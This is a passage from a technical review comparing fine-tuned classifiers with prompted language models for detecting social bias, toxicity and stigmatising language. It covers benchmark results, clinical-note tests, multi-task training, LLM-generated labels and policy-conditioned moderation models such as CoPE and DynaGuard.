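Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 was trained on HateCheck. It scored 0.85 there without a definition, the highest score in their experiment, and every definition they added lowered its score. Flan-T5, the only one of the three models known not to have trained on these datasets, improved with nearly every definition. This difference is consistent with their suspicion, but the two models also differ in design and training, and Llama-3 might have learned from other data a notion of hate speech that suits HateCheck.

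Casanova and colleagues tested directly for memorised texts by giving each model the first 40% of a text and measuring how closely its continuation matched the rest. After they removed differences between datasets, three measures of the match correlated slightly negatively with accuracy (−0.15 to −0.19). The ability to reproduce the texts therefore doesn't explain why some models do better than others on the same dataset.

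This is less reassuring about the scores themselves. If every model had been trained on a dataset, all their scores on it could be too high, and the comparison would remove that shared advantage along with the other differences between datasets. A model could also have memorized a label without being able to reproduce the text. A model trained on a dataset's paper might describe toxicity in words close to the dataset's definition, which could produce part of the 0.41 correlation between the two.

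Testing a model on texts written after its training ended would help show whether it had already seen a dataset's test data. Annotators would label new articles or posts using the dataset's guidelines, so the model could not have seen the texts or their labels. If the new texts were as difficult as the public test set, a clearly lower score on them would suggest that the model had seen the public set in training. Shuffling the definitions can't show this, because a model would keep its original answers whether it had memorized the labels or was relying on their names.

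## Direct comparisons of fine-tuned and prompted detectors

Published comparisons disagree mostly because fine-tuned classifiers are trained on labelled examples from a particular dataset, their home dataset. In every comparison below, the best classifier beat the best prompted model on the classifier's home dataset. On datasets that the classifiers had not been trained on, they won some comparisons and lost others. A prompted model may also have been trained on a public benchmark by accident.

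### Twelve datasets, all seen in training

Majumdar and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, on their pool of 46,781 texts from twelve datasets. Each detector had to name which of nine characteristics a text targets. The researchers fine-tuned encoders and versions of GPT-2, an older text-generating model, with 125 million to 1.5 billion weights. They prompted larger models, with 8 to 72 billion weights, using a written policy and up to ten labelled examples. The table simplifies the results to a yes-or-no verdict, and its balanced accuracy figures are calculated from the published error rates.

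| Detector | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 102 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 36 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 13 |
| GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 591 |
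| Qwen-2.5-72B, ten examples | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 630 |
| GLM-4-9B, ten examples | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 385 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B, ten examples | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 371 |

Every fine-tuned model had a higher F1 than every prompted one. The smallest gap, between GPT-2-large (0.894) and Llama-3.1-70B (0.888), is about as large as the margin of error.

The F1 gap of 0.05 between DeBERTa-v2-XL and Llama-3.1-70B looks small because about 74% of the test texts are biased, and false alarms barely affect F1 when so many texts are biased. The two models miss almost the same share of biased texts, but of the 258 unbiased texts in every 1,000, Llama would wrongly flag 144 and DeBERTa 58.

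The fine-tuned models in the table were trained with a loss that gives extra weight to rare labels. For RoBERTa-large, this weighting cut the share of missed texts from 10% to 3% but raised the false positive rate from 22% to 33%. Some of the differences between the classifiers therefore come from how readily each one flags a text.

Because the classifiers had trained on all twelve datasets, these scores don't measure transfer. The paper's appendix reports tests of how to choose the examples in a prompt, but no test of a classifier on a dataset left out of its training. Leaving out each dataset in turn would take only twelve more training runs per classifier.

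### Where the encoder's lead comes from

DeBERTa's advantage varies greatly between datasets. The table gives F1 scores for DeBERTa and for two Llama models with ten examples in the prompt. It leaves out the three datasets that have no unbiased texts, and WinoQueer, on which all three detectors score above 0.9.

| Dataset | Llama Guard-3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeBERTa-v2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
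| ToxiGen | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| StereoSet | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| RedditBias | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| BBQ | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| BEC-Pro | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Winogender | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| WinoBias, type 1 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| WinoBias, type 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

DeBERTa and Llama-3.1-70B perform equally well, within the margin of error, on HateXplain, ToxiGen and StereoSet. DeBERTa's largest leads are on BBQ, Winogender and WinoBias. Those three datasets and BEC-Pro make up 30% of the benchmark.

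BEC-Pro, Winogender and WinoBias all concern gender and occupations and, like BBQ, consist largely of repeated sentence patterns. A classifier can learn from the training split which patterns go with which label. This is a better explanation for a perfect score on BEC-Pro than a perfect grasp of gender stereotypes.

The labels also follow a convention that is hard to guess. The policy in the prompt treats a link between gender and occupation as biased if it fits a common stereotype and as safe if it reverses one. Many readers would see no bias in an ordinary sentence about a female nurse, and a prompted model may also label it unbiased. Llama's 0.42 on WinoBias could therefore reflect a narrower definition of bias as much as poor detection.

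Llama Guard does well on hateful posts and has the highest score on ToxiGen. It detects almost none of the bias in the gender and occupation datasets, even though the policy lists stereotypes about gender and professions as bias. These scores support Majumdar and colleagues' conclusion that such moderation models are not enough for auditing text for social bias.

### What the examples in the prompt add

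Majumdar and colleagues compared prompts containing the most similar training texts with prompts containing random ones. The table's last column gives the share of texts for which the detector named exactly the right characteristics.

| Detector | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 0.83 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ten random examples | 0.84 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ten retrieved examples | 0.89 | 65% |
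| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 83% |

Random examples show the task and the answer format, but they barely helped. Retrieved examples also show how the benchmark labels particular kinds of text. For instance, the benchmark counts bias against Jewish people as both race and religion. This rule is not in the written policy and is hard to infer without examples, but a few similar labeled texts make it clear.

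The retrieved examples mostly reduced misses, from 15% to 5% of biased texts. False alarms rose slightly, from 53% to 56% of unbiased texts.

Smaller models can gain even more from examples. The zero-shot prompt in *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025) asks whether a sentence contains a bias but doesn't define bias. Adding five labelled examples raised Llama-3-8B's macro-F1 from 0.44 to 0.55 on the ToxicBias dataset and from 0.32 to 0.69 on StereoSet. Gemma-7B's score on ToxicBias rose only from 0.48 to 0.50.

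### Texts that target two groups

About 12% of the biased texts in the benchmark target more than one characteristic, such as a joke about Black women. For each pair of characteristics, Majumdar and colleagues compared the false negative rate on texts that target both with the rate on texts that target only one. The table shows the larger of the two differences.

| Detector | Gender and sexual orientation | Gender and race |
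|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, ten examples | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The two large prompted models do better here than most of the classifiers, but only when their prompts include retrieved examples. Without examples, Llama's gap for gender and sexual orientation is the largest in the table.

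RoBERTa-large misses only 3% of biased texts overall, so most of its errors on these texts are probably cases where it named one group and left out the other. Such errors matter little for a yes-or-no filter, but they would make an audit that reports who is targeted undercount abuse of people who belong to both groups.

### Clinical notes from two hospitals

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, compared fine-tuned and prompted detectors on medical records and also tested them on records from a second hospital. They defined bias as wording that casts a patient in a bad or good light. The researchers listed 55 terms that can signal bias, such as "noncompliant" and "pleasant", and extracted short passages around them. They took 1,015 passages from childbirth notes at Mount Sinai in New York and 275 from MIMIC-IV,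 a research collection of discharge summaries from a Boston hospital.

Three clinicians labelled the highlighted term in each passage as stigmatising, privileging or neutral. They agreed closely on 100 passages that all three labelled, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.86. The researchers used 60% of the New York passages for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

The main encoder, GatorTron, has 345 million weights and was pre-trained on clinical text. The prompted models were Llama-3.3-70B and Med42-70B, a Llama model further trained on medical text. For the "optimised" prompts, software rewrote the instruction and chose examples based on scores on the New York data. All the detectors in this table received the key term along with the passage.

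| Detector | F1, New York | F1, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Med42-8B, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Med42-70B, optimised prompt | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, optimised prompt | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no examples | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The title's advice holds for the New York notes, where every fine-tuned model beat every prompted one. On the Boston notes, GatorTron's lead over Med42-70B shrank from 0.09 to 0.04, well within the margin of error, and the other three fine-tuned models scored below Med42-70B. GatorTron may also have had an advantage because, according to Landi and colleagues, its pre-training included MIMIC-IV notes.

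The paper describes GatorTron's loss as a 44% drop, but its own scores, 0.957 and 0.660, give a drop of 31%. Llama-3.3-70B's score also fell, by 0.18, even though it had no training examples from either hospital. Much of GatorTron's loss of 0.30 may therefore come from the Boston passages being harder. One likely reason is that the Boston sample has five passages for each term, so rare terms count as much as common ones, whereas the New York sample has up to 127 passages for a single term.

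The same clinicians labelled both sets under the same instructions, so a change of definition is unlikely to have caused the drop. But some words have different uses in the two sets. In the childbirth notes, "difficult" described a delivery and was neutral, while a Boston note called a patient "a difficult historian", which the clinicians labelled stigmatising. A classifier trained on the childbirth notes can learn that "difficult" is neutral and then miss the stigmatising use in the Boston notes.

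Landi and colleagues also trained on Boston text and tested on New York text. GatorTron had the best score on the Boston test passages, 0.80, and scored 0.71 in New York. Med42-70B, with a prompt optimised on Boston text, scored only 0.57 in Boston but 0.77 in New York. A fine-tuned Med42-8B scored even higher in New York, 0.82, but only 0.56 in Boston, so a developer choosing by Boston scores would have had no reason to pick it. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted without any examples, scored 0.78 on part of the same New York notes, which is also higher than GatorTron's 0.71.

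The researchers conclude from the results in both directions that training on varied medical specialties matters more than differences between hospitals. Their design can't separate these two effects, because the hospital and the specialties changed together.

The prompts also put the language models at a disadvantage. When the prompt omitted the key term, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.34 instead of 0.78, because it didn't know which word the clinicians had judged. Even the prompts that included the term left out the clinicians' rules, under which a term is neutral if it refers to somebody other than the patient or belongs to template text. GatorTron could infer these rules from about 600 labelled passages, while the prompted models had to guess them or pick them up from a few examples. The study therefore doesn't show how well the prompted models would do with the clinicians' own instructions.

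### Tagging individual words

Powers and colleagues compared encoders with decoders (language models, such as Llama, that write text one token at a time) on a task with a stricter output format. Each detector had to label every word of a GUS sentence with the right combination of the dataset's three bias tags, or mark it neutral.

An encoder scores each token it reads, so its tags always line up with the text. A decoder has to write out a list of tags, and if the list is one tag too long or too short, a program can't match it to the sentence.

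| Model | Macro-F1 | Sentences with a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned (GUS-Net) | 0.80 | 100% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 100% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Medium, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.37 | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.31 | 58% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ten examples | 0.38 | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, five examples | 0.37 | 45% |

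The decoders' F1 scores count only usable answers, so the gap in F1 leaves out the decoders' failures to produce one. Formatting errors may also lower the scores of usable answers. If a model adds an extra tag early in the list and omits one near the end, the list has the right length but every tag in between is on the wrong word. The published scores don't distinguish these errors from wrong judgments about bias.

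This comparison supports encoders more strongly than it supports fine-tuning. Llama-3.3-70B is the only model that Powers and colleagues both fine-tuned and prompted, and it scored higher with prompting, although the usable answers under the two methods came from different sentences. The encoders also went through the training data up to 20 times, with a loss function tuned for rare tags, while the decoders went through it once. With a poor setting for that loss function, BERT's macro-F1 fell to 0.42, close to the decoders' scores.

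The fine-tuned decoders could sometimes explain bias that they failed to tag. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to name the biased elements without having to align tags with words, it gave a sound explanation of the bias in "Young men are always causing trouble". The paper prints only four such answers, and two of them are good. A fairer test would have decoders quote the biased words and use a program to locate them in the sentence.

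### One model with and without fine-tuning

Most of these comparisons change the model as well as the method. Bin Shiha's (2026) University of Leeds doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in Higher Education Online Content*, avoids this by testing GPT-4o mini with the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. The passages came from open teaching materials in the humanities and were labelled "bias", "potential bias" or "not bias", and the prompt explained each label.

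The training set had 146 passages, including 75 that GPT-4o wrote. On 37 test passages, the fine-tuned model chose the right label for 30 (81%) and the original model for 25 (68%). Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, prompted in the same way, each got 26 right. When an answer also had to name every type of bias correctly, the fine-tuned model was right on 57% of the passages and the original on 43%.

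The test set is too small to show reliably which model is better. Even if the fine-tuned model was right on every passage that the original got right, a lead of five passages would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Any passages that only the original got right would make the evidence weaker.

Bin Shiha also ran both versions on transcripts of data science lectures and reported that fine-tuning carried over poorly. The transcripts were unlabelled, so the test could not measure either version's accuracy.

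### Which kind of detector wins

The table below combines these results with those from earlier sections. For each test, it compares the strongest classifier with the strongest prompted model. For the clinical notes, "strongest" means the best score on notes from the hospital used for training, since a developer would have to choose on that basis.

| Study and test data | Fine-tuned model | Alternative | Had the classifier trained on the target dataset? | Winner and margin |
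|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues, twelve datasets | DeBERTa-v2-XL | Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples | Yes | Fine-tuned, 0.05 F1 |
| Landi and colleagues, New York | GatorTron | Med42-70B, optimised prompt | Yes | Fine-tuned, 0.09 F1 |
| Powers and colleagues, word tags | BERT | Llama-3.3-70B, ten examples | Yes | Fine-tuned, 0.42 macro-F1 |
| Bin Shiha, teaching materials | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4 Opus | Yes | Fine-tuned, 9 points of accuracy |
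| Shejole and Bhattacharyya, StereoDetect | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Fine-tuned, 0.35 F1 on stereotypes |
| Fan and colleagues, ToxiGen | ToxiGen classifier | DeepSeek-R1-32B with rules | Yes | Fine-tuned, 20 points of accuracy |
| Fahs and colleagues, BABE | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, NLI zero-shot | Yes | Fine-tuned, 0.22 macro-F1 |
| Landi and colleagues, Boston | GatorTron | Med42-70B, optimised prompt | No | Fine-tuned, 0.04 F1 |
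| Landi and colleagues, New York | GatorTron | Med42-70B, optimised prompt | No | Prompted, 0.06 F1 |
| Shejole and Bhattacharyya, StereoDetect | Detector trained on EMGSD | Llama-3.1-8B | No | Prompted, 0.05 F1 on stereotypes |
| Fan and colleagues, four other datasets | ToxiGen classifier | GPT-4o with rules | No | Prompted, 23 points of accuracy |
| Fahs and colleagues, BASIL | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, NLI zero-shot | No | Fine-tuned, 0.16 macro-F1 |

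Fine-tuned models outperform prompted models in all seven tests on datasets they had trained on. In the other five tests, prompted models do better in three and fine-tuned classifiers in two, but neither of those two results is strong evidence for classifiers. One classifier was compared with an NLI model, not a prompted one. In the other test, the classifier's lead is within the margin of error, and GatorTron's pre-training included notes from the target collection.

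The results that favor prompted models have weaknesses too. These models' largest lead, over the ToxiGen classifier, comes mostly from the written rules. The classifiers trained on ToxiGen and EMGSD were also easy to beat because their training data was narrow. None of these studies compares a classifier trained on several varied datasets with a prompted model given good written rules, on a dataset new to both.

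The newest prompted models in the table are from 2025, and most are older. Stronger prompted models may narrow the lead that classifiers have on the datasets they were fine-tuned on, particularly where a written policy determines the label. These models would still need examples or fuller instructions to follow a convention that the policy leaves out.

### Speed, cost and labels

Fine-tuned classifiers are much faster than prompted language models. At the speeds Majumdar and colleagues measured, checking a million texts one after another would take RoBERTa-base under four hours, DeBERTa-v2-XL 28 hours, and Llama-3.1-70B, prompted with ten examples, almost seven days. Processing texts in parallel would shorten all three times.

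The measured times aren't directly comparable, because the researchers ran the classifiers on their own hardware but used the prompted models through an online platform. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B took less than twice as long as Llama-3.1-8B, though it has nearly nine times as many weights. The platform probably gave the larger model more hardware or added a fixed delay to every request. The difference in computation between a small encoder and a 70-billion-weight model is therefore likely to be larger than the measured times indicate.

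Fine-tuning itself takes little computing power or money. Fahs and colleagues and Powers and colleagues each trained their encoders on a single T4, a modest graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Bin Shiha paid OpenAI $0.74 for all the fine-tuning runs of GPT-4o mini.

Labeling text costs far more than computing. Training sets in these studies range from 146 passages in the Leeds thesis to about 24,800 texts in the twelve-dataset benchmark. GatorTron needed about 600 passages to reach 0.96 on New York notes, while the BABE classifiers trained on about 2,700 sentences. At the speed of BABE's annotators, five people would spend about 340 hours in total voting on 2,700 sentences.

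Prompting saves labelling work only if the prompt does not need a large labelled collection. The ten examples in each of Majumdar and colleagues' prompts came from the same training pool that the classifiers used. The optimised prompts for clinical notes also used the same labelled passages as GatorTron. In both studies, the prompted models therefore required as many labels as the fine-tuned models to reach their best scores on the dataset they were developed on, and those scores were still lower than the fine-tuned models' scores.

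Prompting saves more when the definition changes, because only the classifier needs a new training set. With either method, the user needs some labelled texts to measure the error rates under the new definition. With 200 unbiased texts, an estimated false positive rate of 25% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

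## Training detectors to work under several definitions

Researchers have tried to combine a fine-tuned classifier's speed and accuracy with a prompted model's flexibility in four ways:

| Approach | What the detector reads | Source of the training labels | What a new definition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on many datasets | The text | Existing datasets | New labels and a new output head |
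| Training a model to reason from rules | The text and one set of rules | Existing datasets | New rules, and probably retraining |
| Training on a language model's labels | The text | A prompted language model | New machine labels and retraining |
| Training a model to read policies | The text and any written policy | Separate labels for each of many policies | A new policy |

### Many datasets at once

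Media bias researchers began by pooling datasets. In *Introducing MBIB*, Wessel, Horych and colleagues (2023) reviewed 115 datasets and combined 22 into the Media Bias Identification Benchmark (MBIB), which covers eight tasks, including linguistic bias, political bias and hate speech. No single dataset covered a whole task, so they deliberately combined datasets with different definitions. They converted every label to "biased" or "not biased", which lets one classifier with a single output head train on all the datasets in a task.

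This conversion puts very different kinds of text under one label. The linguistic bias task combines BABE's slanted news sentences, RedditBias's negative stereotypes and Wikipedia sentences that editors marked as not neutral. In the political bias task, over 99% of the texts come from BIGNEWS, which has 2.3 million news sentences labeled by the political rating of their outlet. Wessel and colleagues merged "left" and "right" into "biased", so a plain factual sentence counts as biased if a left-leaning or right-leaning outlet published it. BIGNEWS also supplies over 99% of the texts in the cognitive bias task, although MBIB defines cognitive bias as readers' choices about which articles to read and which sources to trust.

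A single output head has to average conflicting labels. For a given kind of text $x$, let $p_k(x)$ be the share that dataset $k$ labels biased, and let $w_k(x)$ be the share of such training texts that come from dataset $k$. The probability with the lowest cross-entropy loss is

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,p_k(x)$$

Suppose three quarters of these texts come from a dataset in which 10% are labelled biased, and the rest from one in which 90% are. The best single probability for the classifier to give is 0.30, which is wrong for both datasets. With a threshold of 0.5, it would label all of these texts unbiased, as the larger dataset usually does. A classifier that recognises each dataset's style could apply both definitions, but the style of a new text would then determine which one it used, and the user couldn't choose.

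Separate output heads avoid the averaging. All the datasets share an encoder, which turns the text into a vector $C$, but each dataset has its own matrix $W_k$:

$$P_k(\text{label} \mid x) = \text{softmax}(W_k C)$$

In the example, one head can output 0.10 and the other 0.90 for the same text, which lowers the average loss from 0.61 to 0.33.

In *MAGPIE*, Horych, Wessel and colleagues (2024) used this design on a much larger scale. They trained RoBERTa on 59 tasks from 46 datasets, with 1.2 million sentences in total and a separate head for each task. The tasks ranged from media bias and gender bias to sentiment, fake news and stance. Each training step used the same number of texts from every task, so the largest datasets couldn't dominate training.

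The tasks can still conflict inside the shared encoder. Each task produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to lower that task's loss. If two gradients point in opposite directions, they partly cancel. MAGPIE's training used a memory-saving version of PCGrad, a method that removes the part of one gradient that opposes another:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B \quad \text{if } g_A \cdot g_B < 0$$

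Horych and colleagues then fine-tuned the resulting encoder on BABE. The table gives average F1 scores over 30 training runs.

| Training before BABE | F1 on BABE |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa's ordinary pre-training only | 0.808 |
| Wikipedia sentences edited for neutrality (DA-RoBERTa) | 0.778 |
| Ten random tasks | 0.819 |
| Ten tasks selected for similarity to BABE | 0.823 |
| All 59 tasks | 0.841 |

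Training on more tasks gave a better result, even though many of the tasks interfered with one another. Training related tasks together improved only the hate speech and stance groups on average. Adding tasks from other groups lowered scores on the emotion tasks by an average of 6.6%.

None of these scores measures transfer to an unseen dataset, because MAGPIE trained on BABE before being tested on it. MAGPIE also beat earlier models on five of MBIB's eight tasks, but its training data included other texts from MBIB. The original MBIB tests have the same limitation, since each model trained on four fifths of the pooled texts and classified the remaining fifth. Separate heads don't handle a new definition either, because a user would have to choose an existing head or label enough texts to train another.

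Later results also cast doubt on how much the extra tasks help on BABE itself. Fahs and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 by fine-tuning RoBERTa on BABE alone, and Ghosh and colleagues reached 0.93. These scores come from different test splits, which can change results a great deal. DA-RoBERTa, for example, scored 0.81 in its original paper, 0.78 in the MAGPIE paper and 0.84 in Ghosh and colleagues' test, a range nearly twice MAGPIE's gain of 0.033 over plain RoBERTa. The gain is probably real under MAGPIE's own procedure, but careful tuning on BABE alone may achieve as much.

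### Learning to reason from rules

Fan and colleagues trained BiasGuard to reason through the same rules they gave to prompted models. They started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it on texts from ToxiGen and RedditBias.

In the first stage, a larger teacher model with 32 billion parameters wrote four step-by-step analyses of each text. The researchers checked the verdicts against the dataset's labels, then fine-tuned the smaller model on the analyses.

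In the second stage, the smaller model wrote eight analyses of each text. The researchers paired analyses that reached the dataset's label with analyses that didn't, and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a correct analysis $r_w$ and an incorrect analysis $r_l$ of the same text $x$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(r_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(r_l \mid x)}\right)$$

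Here $\pi_0$ is the model after the first stage, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct analysis becomes more probable relative to the incorrect one. The constant $\beta$ controls the penalty for moving far from $\pi_0$.

BiasGuard's accuracy was 73% on ToxiGen and 79% on RedditBias, the two datasets it had trained on. On the three that were new to it, its accuracy was 81% (Implicit Toxicity), 74% (SBIC) and 71% (the Gab Hate Corpus). Fan and colleagues emphasise that it had the highest accuracy on three of the five datasets. The averages below, calculated from the published scores, separate the new datasets from the ones it had trained on.

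| Detector | ToxiGen and RedditBias | Three unseen datasets | SBIC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasGuard | 76.2% | 75.4% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o with rules | 71.7% | 75.6% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3-8B with rules | 67.3% | 75.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with rules | 71.2% | 74.7% | 93.6% |

BiasGuard clearly outperforms the prompted models on the datasets it trained on, but on the unseen datasets it does no better than they do on average. It compares worst with them on SBIC, where its teacher, DeepSeek-R1-32B, scored almost 20 points higher. SBIC's sample is small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. One possible reason is that ToxiGen and RedditBias consist of texts about social groups, so BiasGuard had little training on the personal insults common in SBIC.

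Another possible factor is that an analysis counts as correct in training if its verdict matches the dataset's label, whether or not it follows the rules. If a ToxiGen statement is harmless under the rules but is labeled "toxic", the second stage makes the analysis that followed the rules less probable. This could happen often, because human annotators disagreed with many of ToxiGen's "toxic" labels. The rules also stayed the same throughout training, so the model could lower its loss without learning to respond to changes in them.

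### Language models as annotators

A prompted model can also label the training data for a small classifier. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych and colleagues used this method to build Anno-lexical, a dataset of 48,330 news sentences labelled for lexical bias. The expensive language models label each sentence once. After that, the user runs only the classifier, which is about a hundred times smaller than the largest of those language models.

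The researchers tested 13 language models on BABE's training sentences and chose three open ones: Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B. For each news sentence, the prompt included the eight most similar sentences from a pool of 100 BABE examples, each with its human label and an explanation written by GPT-4. Each news sentence received the label that at least two of the three models gave it. The news sentences came from outlets across the political spectrum, and the researchers selected them so that half of those from each part of the spectrum were biased.

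They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 34,000 of these sentences. The table gives Matthews correlations, with only lexical bias counted as biased in BASIL.

| Detector | BABE | BASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, prompted | 0.569 | – |
| OpenChat 3.5, prompted | 0.588 | – |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 0.614 | – |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.639 | – |
| RoBERTa, 34,000 machine labels | 0.662 | 0.205 |
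| RoBERTa, 3,000 machine labels | 0.638 | 0.201 |
| RoBERTa, 3,000 human labels from BABE | 0.678 | 0.174 |

The classifier outscored each of the models that labelled its training data by 0.05 to 0.09. This is possible because some labelling errors are random. If the models label most sentences of a certain kind correctly and only a few incorrectly, the classifier can learn the correct label. It can't correct errors that the models make consistently. Its lead over their majority vote is only 0.023, which could be chance because the test had 1,000 sentences and there was only one training run.

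With 3,000 training sentences each, the classifier trained on human labels scored 0.04 higher on BABE than the one trained on machine labels. A classifier trained on 34,000 machine labels still scored slightly lower than the one trained on 3,000 human labels. The human labels had an advantage on BABE because they came from the same annotators as the test labels. But the machine labels weren't independent of BABE either, since Horych and colleagues used it to choose the annotator models and to give those models examples.

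Neither classifier was trained on BASIL, and both did poorly on it. Horych and colleagues report that the Anno-lexical classifier did significantly better than the one trained on BABE, using McNemar's test, which compares how many sentences each classifier gets right that the other gets wrong. But the published precision and recall imply that the Anno-lexical classifier made about 17% more errors in total, because it had more false positives, so a significant result should favour the classifier trained on BABE. The Anno-lexical classifier's Matthews correlation is higher because its recall is higher.

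The researchers also edited sentences in ways that should or should not change the label. When they replaced one minority group with another, the Anno-lexical classifier's label stayed the same 85% of the time and the BABE classifier's 90%. The Anno-lexical classifier was also slightly more sensitive to changes in place names and pronouns. It did much better when they inserted loaded words such as "shockingly" into neutral sentences, flagging 66% of them, while the BABE classifier flagged 41%.

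This method makes it cheaper to adopt a new definition, but the classifier itself is no more flexible. The user has to change the prompt and its examples, have the language models label the sentences again, and retrain the classifier. Horych and colleagues also still needed human labels to choose and guide the language models that did the annotating. Better annotators could improve the results. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 0.68 and 0.83 on BABE's training sentences, but the researchers left it out because of its cost. Newer models would probably do better than the three from 2023 that they used.

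### Classifiers that read a policy

A detector can switch definitions without retraining if it receives the definition along with the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. They take a written policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies, and classify the text (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI built them from its general-purpose gpt-oss models. It trained an earlier internal version with reinforcement learning, rewarding classifications that matched those of human experts.

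A model trained with a policy in its input can still learn to ignore the policy if every training text has the same label under every policy, because it can then learn the labels from the texts alone. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *CoPE* by training on policies that contradict one another. Each example consists of a policy, a text and the correct label under that policy, and the same text appears with different labels under different policies.

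The benefit depends on how often the policies disagree. Let $s(x)$ be the share of training policies that text $x$ violates. A model that ignores the policy can do no better than give the more common label for each text, so its lowest possible error rate is

$$\text{average over texts of } \min\big(s(x),\, 1 - s(x)\big)$$

Suppose a text violates two of five policies. A model that ignores the policy does best by always passing the text, and is still wrong 40% of the time. If a text violates all five policies or none, the model can label it correctly without using the policy, so training on that text doesn't teach it to use the policy. Texts that violate some policies but not others are therefore the most useful for training.

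Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote policies on seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and toxicity. For each subject, they wrote a moderate policy and four variations, from very permissive to very strict. A model could still rely on how strict each policy is overall. For some subjects, they therefore also made smaller changes that a model can detect only from the policy's details, such as removing one group from a hate speech policy's list of protected groups.

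The method needs policies that different readers would apply in the same way, because a model given a vague policy can label texts by its own standard of harm instead. To find vague passages, the researchers had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning. A labelling system based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same texts. Where the labels differed, the researchers reviewed them and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

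The training data for *DynaGuard* relies more on varied rules than on contradictory ones. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 500 rules for chatbots, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Many of the rules concern business matters, such as not giving discounts. Language models wrote conversations that followed or broke the policies. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, whereas DynaGuard was trained to check a whole policy at once.

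### Results on new policies

For CoPE's main tests, Chakrabarti and colleagues held back both texts and policy variations from training. The last row of the table gives results for an outside hate speech dataset.

| Test | CoPE (9 billion weights), F1 | GPT-4o, F1 | Llama-3.1-8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
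| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ethos (hate speech) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, in every row. These are good results for policies that were not in its training data. But the new policies were variations on ones it had trained on, and the test labels came from the same GPT-4 system, with human corrections. Both make the test easier than one that uses a policy from an unrelated organisation.

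Ethos is a more independent test, but CoPE's score on it is weak evidence that CoPE follows policies. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.83 and ShieldGemma 0.82, almost matching CoPE, although both were built around fixed categories of harm. This suggests that a detector can score well on Ethos without closely applying the dataset's definition.

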